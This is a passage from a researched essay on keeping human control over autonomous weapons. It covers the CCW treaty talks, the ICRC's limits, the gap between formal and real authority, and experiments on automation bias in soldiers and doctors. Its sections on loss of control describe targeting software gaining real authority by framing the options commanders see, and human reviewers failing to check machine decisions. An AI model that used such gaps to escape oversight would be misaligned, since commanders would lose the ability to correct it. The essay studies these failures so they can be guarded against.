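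One proposed edit would have required people to remain able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore raised the most practical objection. It doubted that anyone could intervene meaningfully when air defences may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat. This is a sound objection to a rule for all autonomous weapons, but it has little relevance to a munition that searches a valley for hours.

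The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a position between these. It told the meeting that the laws of war require humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. This is close to the theory of tracking, which also does not depend on humans being able to intervene.

### What the draft would have required

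The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December working draft, describes what human control might involve. A human would assess the legal obligations. Those responsible for a weapon would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements so that they could anticipate and control the effects. The system could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, even through machine learning. States would also ensure that people could deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it could destroy or disable itself.

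Under the rule on mission parameters, a munition that lost its link could not go beyond its boundary to serve the colonel's wider intent, which would settle one case from the debate about meaningful human command. The rule on deactivation is weaker than it looks, because its "and/or" lets a system comply if it can shut itself down. If the admiral's boats had been built to shut themselves down at midnight, they would have met this requirement and still have sunk two vessels at eleven, forty minutes after the ceasefire.

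These were measures that states "should" take, and the wording softened during the talks. By the final week the draft no longer included the limit on the number of engagements, and the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for it back. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" could make safeguards optional. Canada said the measures were not cumulative obligations and should depend on context, while the ICRC said all of them were required, even if the details varied. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger version. Austria's delegate later said that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and changes, some of them fundamental, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript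 of a preparatory meeting.

Turkey joined the consensus but stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. It also said that "must" in the text reflects only each state's existing obligations. The elements are not binding, so a state that took the same view could ignore much of the detail without breaking a promise.

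### The November conference

At the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, supporters of a treaty sought a mandate to negotiate one but did not get it. The legal news service JURIST reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate under the consensus rule. Delegates instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument. States will decide after the drafting whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

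The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already govern these weapons. Its delegate had told the preparatory meeting in September that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should choose its forms and methods. This would leave each state as the only judge of its own compliance.

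A bloc of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots gave a higher but looser count of 98. The headline of its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* presents them all as supporters, but JURIST describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

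The number of states supporting a proposal matters less in Geneva than in New York, where the UN General Assembly votes by majority. The Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution of 1 December, referred to the expert group's work "with a view to future negotiations", but such a resolution cannot compel states to negotiate.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks, while the ICRC regretted it. Both reactions are reasonable. The new mandate is to elaborate an instrument, not just discuss its possible elements, but the states that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 will have the same power to block a protocol in 2028.

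### The Red Cross limits

The ICRC has proposed much more definite rules. Since 2021 it has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, how long and over how wide an area the weapon operates, and the scale of its use. It would allow these weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and only under effective supervision by humans who can intervene and switch them off in time.

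The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed the draft elements as a basis for negotiation but objected to gaps, including the lack of a ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to civilians, or to soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also expects police forces and armed groups to acquire these weapons once they exist.

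The other gap was a missing limit on targets, which earlier drafts had included. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, which are likely to remain military objectives after the weapon is launched. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how someone is using them. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the afternoon, and a weapon launched in between may not detect the change.

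This limit would not have protected the school from an attack on a radar parked next to it, since a military radar on a lorry is still a military objective by nature. The limits on area and time are meant to deal with that problem, but the ICRC gives no figures for them. It told the expert group in September that the measures in the draft were modest because they set no maximum area or duration. A commander could therefore set a limit of nine hours instead of ten minutes and still comply, unless an inquiry found that she could not have anticipated the effects over so long a flight. The ban on targeting people would be much easier to apply, because a breach would not depend on what was foreseeable.

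### Voluntary norms or a treaty

A major argument for voluntary norms is that they might include at least one of the United States and Russia, two of the largest military powers, even if both refused to join a treaty. The United States launched a declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, and more than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but not China or Russia. It asks states, among other things, to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Governments can also revise voluntary norms as the technology changes, without waiting for national parliaments to ratify an amendment.

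Opponents of a treaty, including the United States and Russia, have also argued that existing law is sufficient, as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. Russia adds that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does, in which case a preventive ban might lead to more deaths.

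Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law was not written with automated targeting in mind. It forbids indiscriminate attacks but does not specify whether a commander may let a weapon spend nine hours searching for targets. The ICRC similarly warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Austria fears that governments will fill the gap in the law with many different national interpretations. In the expert group's last week, Canada, Turkey and the ICRC read much the same paragraphs in incompatible ways, which supports that concern.

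The treaty side has the better argument on what counts as a breach. A ban on weapons that target people would give soldiers, courts and allies a definite limit to cite, which "appropriate" judgment does not. The case for voluntary norms is stronger on participation, but only if the norms would lead reluctant states to do something they would not have done anyway. Russia's formula, which lets every state choose its own form of control, would not do that.

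### Promises in a losing war

A peacetime promise is some evidence of what a government considers acceptable, and officers may train and buy equipment accordingly. It is weaker evidence of what that government would do if it were losing a war and believed machines could save it. The government would not have to break some of its promises. A country on the verge of defeat has an urgent military need, so an American official could waive the directive's senior review without breaching the directive, and could argue that the "appropriate" level of judgment had fallen.

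A protocol to the convention would be harder to leave. A state that withdraws from the convention must wait a year, and if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the war is over. It therefore could not lawfully leave while losing a war. Recent experience with landmines suggests that this rule might not change behaviour much. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines while they were at peace. Ukraine, which was at war, announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty binds a withdrawing state until the fighting ends.

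Other states would also have to detect that a promise had been broken. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but human control depends on software and procedure. Two drones that look identical may differ only in whether the program waits for a person's approval, and an update can remove that step overnight. The state under suspicion holds the records that would show this. The December 2025 draft left investigations to each state's "internal mechanisms", and in its statement Turkey rejected any reading of the final report that would oblige states to share source code or training data. Nuclear decisions are even more secret, and neither Washington nor Beijing can observe whether the other has kept a human in charge of a launch.

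Limits that engineers build into a weapon are easier to check than rules about judgment. If the enemy recovered one of the admiral's boats, technicians could probably work out how long it could run, what it could recognise as a target and whether it would have returned home after losing its communications link. They could not tell from the wreck whether the admiral had thought carefully before she sent it, or whether the boats her navy launched the next week would have the same limits.

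## How can someone have the authority to decide but not the ability to steer?

The admiral lost the ability to steer her boats because the enemy jammed her radio. A commander can also lose it while every link still works, if she knows too little to do anything but approve what others propose. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how this happens. It distinguishes formal authority from real authority, which is effective control over decisions and is close to the ability to steer. In the paper's example of a company, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often approve whatever their divisions put forward.

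### The uninformed commander

In the model, a principal holds the formal authority and an agent looks for options on her behalf. At first neither can tell the options apart. Each makes some effort to learn what every option is worth, and the principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal succeeds, she picks her favourite, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent succeeds, he recommends his favourite and she accepts. If neither succeeds, they do nothing, because some options are too bad to risk a blind choice.

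A principal can reasonably approve a proposal she cannot judge, because any option she chose in ignorance would probably be worse than the agent's. If she is informed with probability E and he with probability e, he therefore makes the decision in practice with probability (1 − E)e, although nobody has transferred any authority to him and she may overrule him at any time.

The cost to the principal depends on how well their aims match. Let B be her gain from her own favourite, and let α be the share of B that she gets, on average, from the agent's favourite. In the simplest version of the model, α is just the chance that both have the same favourite. Her expected gain, before subtracting the cost of her effort, is

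EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The first part comes from the cases where she knows enough to choose, and the second from the cases where she accepts the agent's choice.

Suppose the principal is a general and the agent is targeting software, with B = 1 and e = 0.9. Early in a war, she has time to study the software's proposals, and E is 0.6. Later, the proposals arrive so fast that E falls to 0.05.

| | E = 0.6 | E = 0.05 |
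|---|---|---|
| Chance that the software decides in fact | 0.36 | 0.855 |
| Chance that neither knows enough and nothing happens | 0.04 | 0.095 |
| General's expected gain if α = 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| General's expected gain if α = 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

The general has the same rank and the same right to overrule the software in both columns. When she is overloaded, she loses about a tenth of her gain if the software's choices suit her nearly as well as her own, but two-thirds if they mostly don't suit her. Formal command therefore protects her very little when she is uninformed and the software's aims differ from hers.

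The general may also misjudge α. Moving from complete ignorance to complete knowledge is worth (1 − eα)B to her, which is 0.19 if α is 0.9 and 0.82 if α is 0.2. If she believes α is 0.9 when it is 0.2, she will value checking the software at less than a quarter of its true worth, and so put too little effort into checking it when the need is greatest.

Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency shift real authority to subordinates. A superior with many subordinates learns less about each one's options, and a superior with a short deadline checks only briefly, or not at all if she trusts the subordinate enough. Commanders in a war fought at machine speed would face both overload and urgency.

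### Where the model may not fit

Applying this model to AI is only an illustration. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that theories of this kind largely predate modern AI and do not cover organisations in which an adaptive AI model makes some of the decisions.

Human agents and targeting software differ in how their effort responds to oversight. A human agent works harder when his superior interferes less, because he is more likely to get his way. The superior therefore gains effort as she loses control, and Aghion and Tirole conclude that firms do best with somewhat overloaded managers. Targeting software does not search harder when nobody overrules it, so the general would lose control without gaining any effort.

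The model also assumes that α is above zero, so the agent's favourite option is at worst a poor choice, but in war it could be a disaster. Suppose the software's choices do the general as much harm, on average, as her own would do good, so that α is −1. If she knew this, she would reject every proposal she could not check, and with E at 0.05 she would still expect to gain 0.05. If she kept approving them, she would expect to lose about 0.8. Her formal authority is therefore worth a lot, but only if she knows when to use it. Aghion and Tirole note that even an uninformed principal can refuse to approve any option until the agent has shown that it is not one of the harmful ones, but this works only if she can verify what the agent shows her.

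Finally, the principal in the model either knows everything relevant or knows that she doesn't. A real general may be confident and wrong, especially if her picture of the battle comes from the same software that proposes the targets. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI decision support, argues that a system can acquire real authority by choosing which options managers see and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still give final approval. The general could read every page of her briefing and still choose only among the options the software had included.

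### What steering requires

Aghion and Tirole's principal can always act on what she knows. The admiral knew about the ceasefire, what her boats would do and what she wanted instead, but she still could not stop them. To steer a system, a commander needs the information, time and means of intervening that Sienicki and Sienicki listed, and also an acceptable alternative if she switches it off. Lacking any one of these can prevent her from steering it.

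The Strategic Defense Initiative, an American project of the 1980s to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically, would have left its commanders short of information. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on its battle-management software and published his objections. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on the history of military automation, revisits them. The software had to tell warheads from decoys, but its designers could not know the characteristics of either before the battle, and no one could test it under realistic conditions. An officer watching the screen would have had little basis for deciding whether to believe what the software reported.

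She would have been short of time as well. Parnas observed that armed forces often make software reliable only by repairing it in the field. Programmers flew out to navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes. An officer who realised after ten minutes that the software was targeting decoys would have had too little time to get it fixed. AI that can repair code in minutes would help, but she would then be relying on a program that nobody had tested.

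Mundane problems can leave someone with the authority to decide but no means of intervening. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) mentions that in 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours. When an incident occurred outside those hours, Switzerland had to call on France and Italy. It had full authority over its own airspace and owned fighter jets, but had none ready to send.

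The fourth requirement, an acceptable alternative, is easy to overlook because the off switch may work. The F-16 fighter is slightly unstable by design, and its flight computer keeps it flyable with constant small corrections. The pilot commands the aircraft but would lose it by switching the computer off. Similarly, if air-defence software began to mistake friendly aircraft for missiles during an attack, its commander could save the aircraft only by switching it off and exposing the city to the attack.

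In one version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent starts a project without asking, and the principal can stop it later, but only at some loss to herself. She steps in only when letting the project continue would lose her more. War can make the loss from stopping a system enormous, so a commander may keep the right to stop it but find fewer and fewer occasions when it makes sense to do so.

### Why the supervisor is out of practice

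In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why it is often too much to expect a skilled person to watch a machine and take over if it fails. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may handle it like a beginner. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct. Operators also usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which makes the job harder. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

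Watching an automated system is difficult too. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control may also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is too big to contain.

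Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in asking people to check a computer's decisions when the computer was given the job because it decides better than they do. She called this "an impossible task", because an operator cannot check the computer's work in real time if it weighs more factors than the operator can and does so faster. The operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

Bainbridge's remedies include regular hands-on practice, simulators, better alarms and automatic shutdown wherever that is simple and cheap. Armed forces are used to drills and could adopt most of these. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and it is hard to keep paying for practice that seems unnecessary. She suspected that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, might require the greatest investment in training. She also reported concern that the automated plants of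 her day relied on supervisors who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. Her case rests on industrial experience, and experiments on how well people catch AI errors test it more directly.

An officer approving targets in a major war would receive them faster than they could review them. Hill and Gerras, the US Army War College professors who predicted an "illusion of human control" in War Room, compare such an officer to Lucy in the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. She hides the ones she misses in her hat and blouse. Her supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

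Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to bundle decisions, defer to the machine and change its settings without permission. An officer might have it show her less information about each case, or let it handle more cases alone. The queue would clear, and her superiors could still believe a human was approving the decisions. Like Lucy's supervisor, they might then speed up the work. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, E would be close to zero even though the organisation chart had not changed.

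Hill and Gerras describe a plausible mechanism but do not measure how often it happens. They also assume that the officer cannot slow the belt. Her army could slow it by adding staff or pursuing fewer targets if it could accept the loss of speed, as it surely could in some campaigns. Their argument is strongest for defence against a fast attack, where the enemy sets the pace.

### Control as setting and attaining goals

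Chin and colleagues object that people discuss losing control of AI without defining control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals can't be things that would happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it to happen. Winning the lottery doesn't count either, because nobody can do it reliably without cheating.

They set four conditions for control:

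- The person or group must be able to set goals and change them later.
- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- Their system must have enough capacity to cope with what its surroundings throw at it, a requirement known in cybernetics as requisite variety.
- The goals of its parts must fit the goals of the whole closely enough.

Requisite variety includes speed and position as well as strength. A missile defence that can stop any single missile may fail against a thousand at once. An army with plenty of troops and guns can lose because it cannot move them to the right place in time.

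Between the jamming and the ceasefire, the boats were still pursuing the goal the admiral had set, so Chin and colleagues would say that she was in control of that particular goal. But she was no longer in control in their broader sense, because she could not have changed the goal.

Chin and colleagues argue that people can also lose control without any machine gaining it. An AI fault that cut a government's communications could stop its ministers from making decisions together, even if the AI had no aims of its own. Conversely, people could remain in control of what matters to them without directly controlling every AI system, just as a general may lose control of one battalion and still win the campaign. Chin and colleagues therefore want anyone who discusses control to specify who has it and at what level.

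A weakness of the definition is that people can adjust their goals to suit their tools. A staff that learned to propose only operations its software handled well would achieve its goals and might appear firmly in control. Chin and colleagues partly address this by counting it as a loss of control when lower goals stop serving higher ones. But someone would still have to remember the higher goals and be willing to say that the operations no longer served them.

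### Commanders and the subordinates they cannot check

An experienced officer could reply that commanders have always relied on subordinates they could not check. No general watches every platoon, and Aghion and Tirole's agents were human. Chin and colleagues say that a shepherd controls a flock without steering each sheep, and that a delivery company controls its deliveries although the drivers decide how to drive. The officer would be right that relying on others is not in itself a loss of command, since no one could command a large army without doing so.

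But armies can make human subordinates safer to rely on. Aghion and Tirole mention recruitment, training, career design and rules that restrict subordinates' actions, all of which can raise α. A commander also has some idea of how high α is from long experience with people. Engineers train machines too, but a commander has less reason to assume that software that behaved well in tests will treat an unforeseen case as she would.

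Machines can also make the same mistake together. If a hundred captains each have a 5 per cent chance of misreading an order, and they err independently, about five will get it wrong and the others can help contain the damage. But a hundred copies of one program may all misread it at the same moment. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that failures may be correlated when institutions depend on shared models.

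People can also object to an order, though they don't always do so. In aviation, an authority gradient is a gap in rank or experience so wide that junior people keep their concerns to themselves. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows this idea and warns that something similar may happen when people delegate to AI. A weapon that carried out every valid command without question would be the extreme case.

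Machines have some advantages over human subordinates. Engineers can run a program through thousands of simulated battles, record everything it does and correct every copy at once, which no general can do with her captains. Software also has no career to protect. These advantages are real where the simulations resemble the war, but Parnas thought nobody could ensure that for missile defence.

Human subordinates can also replace one another. A general who loses confidence in a captain can give the captain's company to a lieutenant the same afternoon. If software has taken over both officers' jobs and the general trusts no other program more, she has no better replacement, like the navy that let its human planners retire.

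## Do people catch a machine's errors when they must approve its decisions?

An officer who approves a machine's proposals is useful only if she stops the bad ones, and she does harm if she also stops many good ones. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and to miss what it does not flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Experimenters have measured how often people make each mistake, which tests Bainbridge's doubts about human checkers, but they have mostly studied volunteers and doctors, and rarely soldiers.

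### Random advice on whether to kill

For *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues built a simple drone-strike game. Participants were first reminded that mistakes could kill children. In each of twelve rounds, they saw eight greyscale images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each image marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

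The robot disagreed with the participant in a random half of the rounds, regardless of the correct answer, so it was right only half the time. It had said when introducing itself that it could make mistakes, but participants did not know its opinions were random, and nobody told them during the game whether their answers were correct.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
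| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Strike decisions reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the rounds where the robot contradicted them, the online participants' final decisions were less accurate than chance. The robot's appearance hardly mattered. People reversed their decisions 65.1 per cent of the time when the machine only displayed its verdict in a text box, and 67.9 per cent of the time when it was an animated humanoid that talked. The finding may therefore also apply to ordinary software.

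Participants deferred selectively. Those who stuck to their answers had been more confident in them beforehand (about 66 out of 100, against 49 for those who gave way), and people were less willing to reverse a judgment that the target was civilian. Deferring was also reasonable given what they knew. They could no longer see the marked image to check it, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If the robot had been right 80 per cent of the time, most of them would have done better by listening to it. The experiments are good evidence that people trust an untested adviser when they are unsure, but they cannot show whether people would catch an error they could check.

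In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, Klichowski (2020) reported a more dramatic result. He asked 1,500 people online to pick a terrorist out of six strangers, using only each stranger's number of Facebook friends and frequency of posting. Almost nobody picked one entirely average stranger unprompted, but 35 per cent did after reading that an AI had. Of 55 people who watched a robot make that choice, over 85 per cent agreed with it. But this result has the same problem, because nothing in the data identified a terrorist and participants therefore had no better answer to abandon.

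### When people can see the evidence

People do much better when they can check the advice against something in front of them. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had 169 students judge whether images of tissue contained more dark cells or more light ones. For half the students, an AI labelled each of the 60 images, and it was always wrong on the ten with one particular mix of colours. Assisted students misjudged 2.21 of those ten on average, against 0.69 for students working alone. They caught nearly eight in ten of the AI's errors, but still made three times as many mistakes as they probably would have made without it. In a later experiment, people went on making the AI's mistakes after the researchers had taken it away. Bainbridge worried that supervisors who have to take over from a machine will have lost their own skills, and this result suggests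 they may also have picked up the machine's faults.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look. An AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers. They did so in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

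How often people followed the AI varied with their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answers 20 per cent of the time after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge gives people confidence in AI before they learn its limits. That is plausible, but the differences are modest, and the rates include changes from wrong answers to right ones as well as the reverse. The study also did not assign people different levels of experience, so those who know a lot about AI may differ from the rest in other ways.

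*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the closest test of future officers, repeated this experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. These percentages cover all the easier rounds, including many in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following it and the comparison group 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI.

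Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one still in testing, a difference that the young civilians mostly ignored. An army would want its officers to make that distinction. But training may not fully explain the gap between the groups. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the public only 52 per cent, little better than guessing, and people who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice. The cadets also took the test three years after the public, when AI was much more familiar. Their low error rate is based on only 20 mistakes.

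### Trained doctors

Medicine offers better evidence on experienced staff. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

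| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the experts misjudged most cases when the suggestion was wrong. These figures do not show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure unaided accuracy. Accuracy rose strongly with correct AI advice and fell below the unaided level with wrong advice.

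Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and critically evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for the quality of their reasoning, and the others scored 84.9 per cent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, the gap on the cases with errors was about twice as large. The course may have helped, which the trial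 could not measure because every doctor had taken it, but it clearly did not stop the errors from lowering their scores.

### People who refuse good advice

In other experiments, people ignored machines that outperformed them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of 50 American doctors access to a language model and left the rest with their usual resources. The median scores were 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with it missed most of the possible gain. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls the result sobering for people who hope that humans and AI will work well together. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist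 care transitions* found no sign in doctors' notes that they were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier experiments. In one, people looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs and preferred their own judgment to that of a more accurate aid. In the other, people lost more trust in an algorithm they saw make a mistake than in a human who made the same one. In the paper's own experiment, 89 participants estimated proportions of coloured dots and most commonly settled somewhere between their own estimate and the machine's. That is a sensible way to handle estimates, but an officer deciding whether to fire a missile has no middle option.

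Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in about 44 per cent of rounds and civilians in about 45 per cent, far more often than they followed wrong advice. These figures probably overstate distrust. Kahn and colleagues counted about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice in total, so they seem to have included many in which the person already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

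Rejecting good advice can cancel the benefit of catching errors. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. An officer who rejects 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones prevents 40 wrongful strikes and blocks 95 lawful ones. The army would make more correct decisions without her. But attacking a family is much worse than leaving a radar standing for another day, so the officer may well be worth having.

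A human and a machine together can also do better than either one alone. Love and colleagues cite an image-classification task in which people did better on some pictures and the AI on others, so combining their judgments could improve accuracy. The gain depends on the two making different mistakes, which is less likely if the officer sees the battlefield only through the targeting software.

### Remedies

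One remedy is to have people make their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 people in Spain, who rated the guilt of defendants in three criminal cases as high, medium or low. An AI gave the wrong assessment in the last case. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66.2 per cent were right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who saw the assessment first.

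Most of the advantage disappeared when people had to confirm or change the AI's assessment. At that step, only 43.2 per cent of those who had judged first gave the right answer, against 34.2 per cent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Few people in either group accepted the AI's wrong assessment outright. Most of those who gave a wrong answer chose "medium", as if to compromise.

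People therefore make better judgments when they record them before seeing the machine's answer, but they often abandon those judgments afterward. An army could address this by bringing in a second officer whenever the first disagrees with the machine, instead of asking the first to reconsider. That would take time and staff, which are scarce in a fast war.

Other ways of forcing people to think have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least for single decisions. But three of them failed in an experiment where 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which such measures made the bias worse, and mentions doctors who grow tired of alerts.

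*AI Watchdog* reports five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. An officer could quickly check a claim that a photograph shows a rocket launcher, but not one that rests on months of intercepted calls. The format of an explanation also matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment with 101 American radiologists in which step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

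Warnings have had some success. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 72 doctors that again put errors into the chatbot's advice on three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw how accurate the chatbot was on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors without these aids, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial did not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. In a war, such a light would be least useful against an enemy decoy that fooled all the models at once.

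Supervisors could also plant known errors among the machine's proposals to keep reviewers alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies, so an occasional planted error might help. Supervisors would need a reliable way to cancel any planted target that a reviewer approved.

### From a screen to a war

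The percentages in these experiments are not forecasts of how commanders would behave. Holbrook and colleagues say that their game was not particularly stressful and did not resemble real targeting. Officers would know more than the volunteers, and would have colleagues to consult and careers to lose. But they would also be tired and frightened, and might have orders to trust the software. Kahn and colleagues point out that such orders could cause errors even if no individual officer were biased.

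The advice in these experiments was also wrong unusually often, between a sixth and half of the time. An officer whose software had been right 500 times in a row would have much less reason to look closely at its next proposal. Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiment on a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Only about a sixth of their volunteers accepted the wrong assessment outright. But officials who use the real system reportedly disagree with it just 3.2 per cent of the time, even though fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Some of that agreement is surely justified, since the system also identifies low-risk prisoners, but the low rate of disagreement suggests that people can approve decisions more automatically at work than in a laboratory.

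The experiments are more useful for comparing conditions. People catch more errors when they can see the evidence and know the task, and there is little reason to think danger would reverse this. But the experiments mostly tested whether people accept a wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues could not measure how often people miss something because the machine gave no alert, which is the error that would matter if a warning system failed to detect an attack.

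These studies also gave the trained participants more time than they might have in a war. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case and could look things up. A leader who received warning of a hypersonic strike would have less time than that to make the whole decision.

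## What do real wars and false alarms show about human control?

Real cases involve the danger, rank and orders that the experiments lacked, but they are harder to interpret because nobody can rerun a war with the machine switched off, and armed forces keep most of the records secret.

### A missile warning and two aircraft

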